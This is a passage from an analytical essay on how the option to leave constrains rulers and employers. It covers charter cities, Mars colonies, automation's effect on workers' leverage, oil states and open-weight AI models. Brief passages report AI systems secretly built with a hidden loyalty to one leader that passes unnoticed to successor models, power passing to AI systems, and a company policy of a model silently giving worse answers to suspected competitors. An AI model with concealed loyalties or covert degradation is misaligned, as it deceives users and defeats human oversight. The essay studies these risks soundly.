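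Businesses in the zones still operate, but without the special laws that attracted them. At its peak, Próspera had about 600 registered firms and 3,500 jobs, the company told El Heraldo for *Zede en Honduras*. Honduras has about 11 million people, so the risk of losing some to Próspera gave its government little reason to treat them better.

The arbitration claim may be Próspera's strongest protection, because it makes closing the zone expensive. But any compensation would go to investors, not to people who had moved there for a job. Honduran taxpayers would pay for a promise made by politicians who had dismissed the judges who stood in their way. The investors can reply that they relied on the law in force, and that nobody will invest in a country that breaks its promises. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer interviewed by El Heraldo, thinks they have grounds for a claim. He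 also points out that Honduras has not taken their property, and that they could keep operating under the same laws as other businesses.

### Other ways of getting permission

A similar plan is under discussion on the Caribbean island of Nevis. The Associated Press's *Tiny Caribbean island turns to Bitcoin tycoon to help save its economy* describes a proposed tax-free zone of 2,670 acres, nearly 12% of the island, under two private companies. The zone would have its own security force and a civil code that property owners could propose changes to, but the national constitution and immigration law would still apply. Nevis is about to lose much of its income from selling citizenship, which helps explain its government's interest. Legislators were due to debate the agreement on 30 November 2026, ahead of public consultations. Some residents say they have received offers for land they never put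 up for sale, while the premier says every sale would be voluntary.

Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, proposed in *The Network State* (2022) that founders start with people instead of land. An online community would organise around a shared purpose, then buy property in several countries, then seek diplomatic recognition. Srinivasan expects a founder to lead the community and unhappy members to leave. Early experiments have resembled long conferences. In 2023 about 200 people spent two months together in a resort in Montenegro, and in 2024 Srinivasan opened a school for would-be founders in Malaysia. No government recognised a network state in the three years after the book appeared. Anyone can start such a community without permission, but its members remain subject to the laws of the country they are in, and that country can refuse them visas.

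In the United States, Donald Trump proposed a contest in 2023 for up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. By 2025 several groups, including people connected with Próspera, were lobbying for cities where companies could test drugs or build nuclear reactors without the usual federal approvals. The proposals did not become law that year. Congress would have to grant most of these exemptions, and a later Congress could withdraw them. Trump's proposal also left open whether residents or developers would govern.

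Hume warned that a prince would still claim the obedience of subjects who left to settle empty land. Most founders of new settlements ask a government for permission first. They get better terms when the government needs investment, but those terms may last only until the next election.

### The colonial company and the consent of residents

European states once chartered private companies to settle and govern land overseas. Utrata (2023), in *Engineering Territory*, argues that Silicon Valley's plans for seasteads, network states and space colonies follow the same pattern. The founders of these projects talk about escaping the state but, in her view, want to rule their own territories. They describe the sea or outer space as empty, turn it into territory and claim the right to govern it. Utrata concedes that modern states are far stronger than the monarchies that chartered the old companies.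 But the balance can change, as it did when the East India Company grew from a modest trading business into the ruler of large parts of India.

Próspera resembles these companies in some ways. It is a foreign-backed business that obtained land and powers of government from a weak state, and people already lived next door. PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese* reports that the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock rose up against the project in 2020 because nobody had properly consulted it. But Próspera has no army and, unlike the companies that conquered Asia, it faced courts that could annul its powers. The Honduran courts did so within five years of its opening.

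The founders answer that their residents consent, since nobody has to move to a new city and anyone who dislikes it can leave. Srinivasan contrasts "51% democracy", in which a majority imposes its choice on everyone else, with a "100% democracy" of people who have all chosen to join. Friedman and Taylor likewise call a new settlement an opt-in experiment.

A company that owns the land also has a reason to govern well, because waste would lower the rents it collects. That incentive weakens once the company sells the plots, because any fall in their value then hurts the buyers instead.

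Consent is a fairly good defence of how Próspera treats an entrepreneur who can fly home. It is a weaker defence of how the zone treats a worker with no comparable job elsewhere, and it does not apply to the villagers of Crawfish Rock, who never opted in. The right to leave lets residents escape the company's power but does not give them control over it. If the company's appointees can block every decision, residents cannot replace the people in charge.

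### Mars as Turner's frontier

Mars is never closer to Earth than about 55 million kilometres, so governments on Earth could not easily remove a settlement there by force. In 1994 the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, who later founded the Mars Society, published *The Significance of the Martian Frontier*, a title borrowed from Turner. Zubrin argued that Western society had become more bureaucratic and less inventive since the American frontier closed. He thought Mars could revive it because the planet was far enough away for settlers to escape old laws and customs, and had the raw materials to support a new civilisation. He expected workers to be scarce there, which would lead settlers to value each person highly and invent labour-saving machines.

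Mars could not relieve much pressure on Earth. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds rockets for the purpose, has set a goal of a million settlers, or about one person in 8,000. Losing so few people would give governments little reason to treat everyone else better, unless the settlers had rare skills or took great wealth with them. Zubrin might reply that Mars would influence Earth by example, as Vermont and Wyoming did.

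Mars also differs from Turner's frontier in what settlers could do with the land. An American settler could clear a field with hand tools and live on what it grew. On Mars the air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's, and people can live only in sealed buildings with machines to make their air. Land would be plentiful, but whoever owned the buildings and machines would own every place people could live. Settlers who could neither set up on their own nor change employers would, like Domar's serfs, gain nothing from the scarcity of labor.

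The cost of the journey could tie settlers to the colony's owner from the start. Musk has suggested that people could borrow the price of a one-way ticket and pay it off by working in the colony. Utrata notes that this idea has drawn comparisons with indentured servitude. Indentured servants in colonial America could at least look for another employer or for land once their term ended. If one company runs a Martian colony, it may be the settlers' lender, employer, landlord and only supplier of air.

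Zubrin has argued, most recently in *The New World on Mars* (2024), that colonies would compete for immigrants, and that free ones would outgrow tyrannical ones. This is Friedman and Taylor's theory applied to another planet. Competition protects people best before they board the ship, while they still have a choice. A colony might treat its first settlers well to attract more, and news of abuse could reach Earth in minutes unless the company running it controlled the radio link. But once a colony had enough people, or could raise its own, it would have less reason to protect its reputation. Children born there would never have agreed to its terms, and after growing up in little more than a third of Earth's gravity, they might not be able to live on Earth.

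### Who controls the air

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has argued since *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2008) that space settlements would be prone to tyranny. On Mars, whoever controls the oxygen can threaten to cut it off, and settlers cannot walk away. Efficient journeys to Earth are possible only about every 26 months and take six months or more, on a ship that belongs to someone else. A Martian settler would be in nearly the same position as Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by jumping into the sea. In the bargaining model, c is so high that the settler has no outside option.

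Rebellion would be dangerous too, because damage to the life-support system could kill the rebels along with their rulers. Cockell also expects even well-meaning officials to justify close surveillance on safety grounds, because one careless or angry person could let the air out of a building. Settlers might willingly accept rules that a tyrant could later use against them.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney similarly argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space colonies are likely to be closed, tightly organised societies rather than free frontier communities. He also fears that colonies that did become independent would turn into military rivals of Earth, able to divert asteroids towards it. A distant colony's government could therefore escape Earth's control while still restricting the freedom of its own residents.

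Musk wants a colony that could survive if supply ships stopped coming. This would protect it from pressure by governments or companies on Earth, but each settler would still depend on the colony. The American colonists had an easier time rebelling because many of them could feed their own families.

Cockell proposes remedies in *Freedom Engineering* (2019) and *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022). He would design settlements so that several independent producers make oxygen, water and other essentials, and so that settlers have a choice of habitats and the means to move between them. He also wants institutions that protect dissent, including independent courts and a free press.

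Having several suppliers protects settlers from any one owner only if the suppliers have spare capacity. Suppose 1,000 settlers get their oxygen from five plants with different owners. If each plant can supply only 200 people, any owner who shuts one down leaves 200 without air. If each can supply 250 and pipes connect them all, the other four can keep everyone alive, so no single owner can threaten to cut off anyone's air. The settlement has to pay for a quarter more capacity than it normally uses. It also has to stop the owners from merging or acting together, which requires a government that they do not control.

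A new colony will probably lack the money and population to carry out all of Cockell's proposals, and its founders may be reluctant to give up control of something they paid for. The workers who run the machines that supply air would have some power of their own, because the owners would also depend on that air. The proposals would be easiest to adopt before the first settlers arrived, but the people they are meant to protect would have no vote at that stage.

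### A free planet in the small print

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, has asked customers to agree in its terms of service that Mars is a "free planet" over which no Earth-based government has authority. Under those terms, disputes on Mars would be settled by principles of self-government that the settlers establish. A contract with internet customers cannot bind governments, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for supervising their own companies in space. The United States would license the launches and could refuse to license more, so it would have considerable power over a colony that still needed supplies.

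That power would weaken as a colony became less dependent on supplies. Utrata expects that governments will have trouble enforcing their laws in space if they rely on private companies to get there. The clause does not specify who would govern the settlers, so a settlement free from Earth's governments could still be a company town. Musk has said he favours direct democracy on Mars, but Utrata cites critics who note that he has not given his workers on Earth any democratic control over his factories.

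Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, prefers large habitats in orbit near Earth, an idea he took from physicist Gerard O'Neill. People could leave these more easily than Mars, but only if someone would sell them transport. O'Neill imagined a multinational company in charge. In the fictional part of his book *The High Frontier*, a settler says the company allows them a good deal of freedom "as long as productivity and profits remain high", and thinks the company wants to avoid another Boston Tea Party.

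### Dangers that could follow settlers from Earth

Musk also presents Mars as insurance against disasters on Earth, including an asteroid strike, a world war and the invention of artificial general intelligence. A self-sufficient colony would be good insurance against an asteroid, because one that hit Earth would miss Mars, but it would offer less protection from AI. When Musk described Mars as a refuge from AI that had turned against humanity, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind answered that the AI would follow people there, according to a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd.

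Settlers on Mars might not escape the risks of AI, because their colony would probably depend on it from the beginning. Robots would have to build much of the colony before people arrived. Software would then run the air, water and power, since a radio message to Earth can take more than 20 minutes each way. If the colony used the same models as Earth, a fault or hidden loyalty in those models could affect both planets. Suppose Earth and Mars each have a 10% chance of disaster. The chance of losing both is 1% if the causes are independent, but 10% if one shared system causes both disasters.

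Deudney adds that colonies could create new dangers by developing technologies that governments on Earth had restricted. A colony could reduce the shared risk by keeping manual controls and using systems that its own people could inspect and repair. But a small settlement is unlikely to have enough workers and skills to do this, so the colonies most in need of an alternative to Earth's AI companies would find it hardest to do without them.

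## Whether leaving still matters when machines replace workers

Rulers have confined people because they needed them. Moscow bound its peasants to the land to feed its soldiers, and East Germany built a wall to keep its workers. The same need gave people bargaining power whenever they could get away. Advanced AI could remove that power, according to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

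1. The threat of leaving restrains a ruler or employer only if they would lose by it.
2. AI and robots could come to do the work of people who leave, so cheaply that rulers and employers would lose little when they go.
3. The threat would then no longer protect the people who stay.

History supports the first premise fairly well. The valley kings of Southeast Asia, for example, replaced runaways with captives. The second premise is a forecast about what machines will be able to do and what they will cost.

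### A machine in the bargaining model

In the bargaining model, a person produces y, could earn w elsewhere and would lose c by moving, so a ruler can take at most y − (w − c). Now suppose that a machine can fill the person's place for m a year. The ruler would get y − m from the machine, and will not accept less than that from the person. They can agree on an amount t only if

y − m ≤ t ≤ y − (w − c).

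The ruler keeps the person only if the machine costs at least as much as the person could get by leaving (m ≥ w − c).

With the earlier figures (y = 100, w = 70 and c = 20), leaving is worth 50 to the person, so the ruler can take at most 50. If m is 60, the ruler could get 40 from a machine, so no threat to leave or strike can make the ruler accept less than 40. The person stays and keeps between 50 and 60. If m is 10, the ruler could get 90 from a machine. The person would leave rather than pay more than 50, and the ruler lets them go because the machine brings in more.

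That person still escapes with 50, but only if the wage elsewhere, w, stays at 70. Employers there can buy the same machines and will not pay 70 for work a machine does for 10. If w falls to 10, moving costs more than it brings in. Foreign governments would also have less reason to admit people for their work. Cheap machines could therefore weaken the escape effect as well as the disciplining effect, unless people can live somewhere without selling their labour.

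The calculation assumes that the machine takes the person's place, as when a farm has room for only one of them. If a ruler can add machines without removing anyone, the ruler still loses whatever a person pays when that person leaves, but the loss may be tiny compared with what the machines produce.

### Three accounts of lost leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to whole societies. They think economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate them and avoid provoking a revolt. This dependence may matter more than elections, but it is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

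AI could gradually end companies' and states' dependence on people without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a state with human soldiers may fall behind a rival with machines. Crime and petty corruption might fall, people might be richer, and elections might continue. But governments would lose less by ignoring citizens who contributed little revenue or labour. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also think that power could pass to AI systems rather than to any group of people.

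Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect people to stay in charge of the most powerful companies and governments, at least for a while, but to lose their reasons for investing in everyone else. They point out that Silicon Valley companies have offered employees free meals and laundry because competitors wanted to hire them. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Companies would first stop hiring juniors and later replace managers too. An employee who threatened to join a competitor would have little leverage if the competitor was buying the same system.

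The curse in Drago and Laine's title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens worse than other countries do. A government funded by oil earns little from educating its people, and they expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies to have the same incentives. They suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices.

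Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and their reluctance to carry out illegal or cruel ones has been an important check on power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how they could be replaced by AI systems that obey a single leader. The systems might do so openly, because a head of state demanded it, or secretly, because someone at an AI company had built in a hidden loyalty. If AI systems designed their successors, they could pass that loyalty on without any human developer noticing.

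A coup would not require a fully automated army, since some have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. Afterwards, if machines could do people's work, strikes would achieve little and the new ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped. Much of this depends on what robots cost. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots would still have to improve a great deal to match people at every task.

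Governments can take precautions against a coup, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no one person commands enough of it to seize power. Those precautions would not restore the influence of taxpayers whose money the state no longer needed. To protect that influence, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and they want ordinary people to control it. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping this gradual loss of influence. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions.

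### Evidence from oil states

No state has yet replaced its workers with machines, so the closest evidence comes from states that get most of their revenue from oil. If governments respect citizens because they need their work and taxes, these states should be less democratic than others.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared democracy scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, for 113 states from 1971 to 1997 with each state's fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of its economy. He also allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's previous score. A rise of one standard deviation in fuel exports, roughly the typical difference between states, was associated with a democracy score 0.49 points lower. For heavy exporters such as Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, the estimated loss was 1.5 points.

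Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. Ross's explanation fits the argument about AI well, since farming employs more people than oil and brings the government less income. But he also thought oil money let rulers buy support and pay for larger armies. A ruler with enough money could do both while still needing workers.

Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil states might therefore have been less democratic for older reasons unrelated to oil.

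Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They plotted resource income and democracy for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They also ran statistical tests, some covering 163 countries, and found no evidence that oil harmed democracy.

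In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found each side partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as the oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had seen that many oil states became more democratic over time, but had not compared them with countries without oil, which became democratic faster.

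In their reanalysis, Andersen and Ross make a good case that oil has helped autocrats since about 1980, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil income lowered democracy scores by 1 point out of 100 over five years assuming the effect of oil changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points assuming it changed in 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They could not prove that government control of the profits caused the change, though the timing fits.

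Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the wider research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found no average effect on existing democracies. The effect of oil, like that of land in the conditional frontier thesis, therefore depends on the institutions in place when the wealth arrives. By analogy, income from AI would be more likely to entrench an autocrat than to turn a democracy such as Norway into a dictatorship.

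The analogy with oil states may understate the danger, because even those states depend on workers. In 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah of Iran's income and helped bring him down. A ruler whose income came from automated data centres would have far fewer workers who could strike.

Oil states also differ in how they treat people they do not need. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that how much welfare rulers in such states provide depends on the threats they see to their own survival. Citizens with no economic leverage can therefore still benefit if the ruler fears a revolt.

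### AI and the cost of leaving

AI could also weaken the threat of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect an advanced surveillance system to predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government. The same system could search messages, track movements and recognise faces at the border to find people planning to leave. This would raise c in the bargaining model.

Closed borders have so far relied on guards who could change their minds, and an automated border would have no such guards. In August 1961 Conrad Schumann, an East German guard, defected by jumping over the barbed wire he was guarding. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an officer at a Berlin crossing, decided to open the gate to the crowd.

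A ruler also needs a reason to keep people from leaving, and cheap machines weaken that reason. The table shows what a ruler gets from each place by using a person or a machine, whichever brings in more. Leaving is worth 50 to the person when the border is open and 10 when it is closed.

| Cost of the machine, m | Ruler gets with an open border | Ruler gets with a closed border | Gain from closing it |
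|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50, from the person | 90, from the person | 40 |
| 30 | 70, from the machine | 90, from the person | 20 |
| 10 | 90, from the machine | 90, from either | 0 |

Suppose guarding the border costs 45 per person. Closing it is then never worth the cost. If AI cuts the cost to 5, closing the border is worthwhile when m is 60 or 30, but not when m is 10. The risk of confinement is therefore greatest if surveillance becomes cheap while people's work is still valuable, which can happen without AI replacing anyone.

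Once machines are very cheap, a ruler may prefer people to leave. Unlike Domar's landlords, who were short of workers, a ruler with machines would have plenty of labour and might want the land for power plants and data centres. The ruler could then evict people, as happened to Native Americans, instead of making them serfs. A government might still stop its critics from leaving so they can't organise abroad.

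### Whether people will still be needed

In late 2026, governments still raise most of their revenue from people's wages and purchases, and people still staff their armies, police forces and courts. Employers can use AI for a growing share of office work, so some workers have less leverage than they did, but a country that lost most of its people would still collapse. How long countries remain this dependent on people depends on what machines cost as well as what they can do.

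*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Each worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them, which is m in the bargaining model. If that computing power has more valuable uses, such as developing fusion energy, m can stay high and people may keep many of their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's conclusion that average wages would be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. But land and energy may also be scarce. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett's argument that landowners could then take a growing share of output, and that wages could fall below what people need to live.

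Workers may lose their leverage even if their wages rise. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. Suppose a country produces 1,000 before AI and pays its workers 600, and later produces 50,000 and pays them 900. The workers earn 50% more, but if they all left, output would fall by less than 2%, whereas before AI the economy would have stopped.

People could also keep power that does not depend on their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct some of the gains to those who lose their jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual change, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Voters who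 see their jobs disappearing may interrupt that advance, and they have most influence while the state still needs them.

Retired people are an encouraging example, because they do well in politics although few employers need them. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* presents an economic model in which being less productive at work helps them politically, because they give up less by spending time on politics. In the model, it also matters that most people expect to grow old. People who expect AI to take their jobs might support the unemployed for the same reason. But pensioners live in states that depend on other citizens, and their votes count because officials and soldiers accept election results. If AI systems loyal to one leader did those jobs, the right to vote would offer much less protection.

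AI companies may also still need new information from people. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and other producers negotiate together over its use. A single writer who withholds an article has little effect, but a large group could demand payment or limits on what companies do with its work. Like Domar's landlords, each member could gain by making a separate deal, and a company needs only one copy of a piece of information. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear that such groups do not break competition law. Their plan could give people some leverage for as long as AI systems cannot produce or collect the information themselves.

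The most hopeful objection is that cheap AI could improve the outside option. A small community with its own robots might grow food, make medicines and repair its buildings without employers or a large state. If this raised w from 70 to 90, leaving would be worth 70 instead of 50. A ruler who still needed these people would have to treat them better, and one who did not would lose little by letting them go. They would be like settlers on free land, but with machines to do the work for which Wakefield's colonists could not find labourers. However, they would have to pay for the machines, secure land and energy that richer buyers might also want, and have AI that its supplier could not switch off.

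## Open AI models as an alternative to the leading companies

Open-weight models are the closest thing today to AI that no supplier can switch off, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing permission. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, which run on computers the companies control. They can therefore raise the price, change the terms or cut a customer off.

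### Free land and free access to AI

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Tanya Verma's essay *The Closing of the Frontier*, written at the time, compared free access to AI with the free land that Turner thought had made Americans independent. Someone with access to the best models can write software or do research without joining a large company, just as a settler could farm without a landlord. If AI companies choose who can use those models, newcomers need permission from firms they may want to compete with.

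Andy Konwinski made a similar complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in July 2026, warning of a "permissioned frontier". Anthropic had recently adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic backed down after researchers objected, but Konwinski criticized it for assuming the decision was its own to make.

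Konwinski favours openness within limits. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies, governments and donors would pool money and computing power so that scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a private lab. He admits that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would push its scientists towards methods those labs overlook. His model is the internet, which stayed open because engineers chose protocols that anyone could use. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy and can last for decades, whereas a commons would have to raise billions of dollars every year or two to train a new frontier model.

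An open AI model has an advantage over frontier land because a million people can download it without using it up, while a homestead supported only one family. But a large model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a settler could work the land with hand tools. Models also go out of date. A farm that fed a family in 1870 could still feed one in 1880, but a model that was among the best a year ago may be no use against competitors with newer ones.

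### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the best open models on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

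Other measurements give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for early 2026 and six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. All these figures exclude models that companies have built but not released.

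A lag of a few months matters little to a company that wants to summarise customer complaints, but much more to someone competing with, or defending against, the owner of the best model. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model three months behind the best can handle tasks about 60% as long, and a model six months behind about 35% as long. The same lag leaves a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up.

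The gap may also be widening. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and American companies are making it harder to train models on their systems' answers.

### What it costs to leave

An open model is free to download, but running it costs money. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes five chips to hold the parameters, and running the model requires additional memory. A hospital or a mid-sized company could buy or rent a machine with enough of these chips, but few households could.

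Smaller models that people can often run on their own computers are much weaker. Tom's Hardware gives two recent ones a score of 20 on an index where the best closed model scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. But small models are improving quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Most users pay a company to run an open model for them instead of buying hardware. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as Chinese ones, though that is the extreme case. Tunguz calculated that the median leading open model in July was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

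The bargaining model shows which customers gain from this alternative. Suppose a task is worth V to a customer when a closed model does it and v when an open one does. The open model costs r to run, and switching to it costs s. The most that the closed model's owner can charge is

p = V − v + r + s.

If V = 100, r = 5 and s = 10, the owner can charge at most 25 for routine work that the open model does almost as well (v = 90). For difficult work, where v is only 20, the limit is 95. Open models therefore hold down the price of routine work much more than the price of work that only the best models can do well.

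### Companies that have switched

Figures from Vercel, which gives developers access to many models through one service, fit this pattern. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports that open models' share of the tokens on the service rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to 71% in September 2026, but that they received only 23% of the spending. Customers therefore paid about eight times as much per token for closed models, presumably because they thought these models were worth the higher price for harder work. The rise doesn't prove that many customers left closed models, since some may have kept using them and given new, simpler work to open ones.

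A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, published in November, gives more detail about individual companies. The committees' Republican chairmen wanted to warn against Chinese models, but they also documented how well the exit option works. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, on servers in the United States, to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

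DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The s in the formula is therefore usually small for DoorDash, which protects the company against Chinese developers as well as American ones.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor and built its main model on an earlier version of Kimi. SpaceX, which develops the closed Grok models, bought Cursor in August. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has since told the committees it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. An open model gave Anysphere an alternative to the large AI companies but did not stop one of them from buying it.

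Some signs suggest that closed companies treat their remaining customers better as a result. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described growing competition in August, with companies resetting customers' usage limits early. But closed companies also compete with one another, so open models may not be the only cause.

Open models put pressure on AI companies only while those companies need outside customers. A company that could earn more by using its best model itself, to trade or to design products, would lose little if its customers left. Open models also do not restore the leverage that workers lose to automation, since an employer can replace people with an open model as easily as with a closed one.

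### Dependence on chips and data centres

Someone who leaves a closed model for an open one still needs a computer to run it on. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of the AI supply chain was in July 2026, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index that competition authorities use:

index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is one supplier's share of the market. Four equal suppliers give 10,000 × 4 × 0.25², or 2,500, and a single supplier gives 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

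| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19%, one company | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies together | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74%, three companies together | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |
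| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from finished models towards chips and raw materials. For AI chips, the study gives only the leading firm's share, 86%, which alone implies a concentration index of at least about 7,400. One exception to the trend is copper mining, which is far upstream but scores 1,206, about the same as the use of AI models.

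The figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between many models, and leaves out people who use a company's own app. It also counts tokens rather than money, which gives cheap open models more weight. A market with many companies can still depend on very few governments. When Akimitsu grouped the makers of leading models by country, the index rose to about 5,500, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

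A high score upstream does not mean that a supplier can switch off someone's model. ASML sells machines to chipmakers and has no control over how a hospital uses chips it already owns. The hospital becomes vulnerable when it needs new chips, or sooner if it rents them, because a cloud company can end the contract. Losing supply matters more than a rise in price. If a metal makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in the metal's price adds less than 1% to that cost, but a chipmaker that cannot get the metal cannot make the chip. Governments can cut off supply, as China did when it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities can do little about such bottlenecks because they can neither create a second ASML nor force a foreign state to sell.

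The number of chips someone owns also determines how much work they can get out of a model. If a town runs an open model on five chips and a company runs the same model on 500,000, the company can do about 100,000 times as much work. Open models can make the quality of AI more equal while the quantity remains very unequal, and quantity may matter more for economic or military power.

Cloud companies such as Microsoft can profit whether customers use open or closed models, since customers may still rent computers from them to run open models. This may explain why some cloud companies support open models. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights spread the gains from AI and prevent customers from becoming locked in to one provider.

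### Who can close the exit

A downloaded model is hard to recall, which makes it safer than most earlier refuges. But the copy soon falls behind, so open models remain a useful exit only if someone keeps releasing better ones. At present this depends mostly on a few Chinese companies. The House committees say these companies are making heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Alibaba did not release the weights of its large Qwen 4 model.

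*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, where a cheap product made customers dependent on whatever the company sold with it. DoorDash's experience suggests that models are easier to replace than telephone networks. The risk of dependence is greater for customers who also build on a Chinese company's cloud services.

Beijing could limit future releases of open models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it would not by itself remove open Chinese models as an alternative. But it would let officials refuse a licence for a model they wanted to keep in China.

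The United States has restricted both closed models and the chips that open ones need. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A downloaded model would have been a useful backup for customers who lost access.

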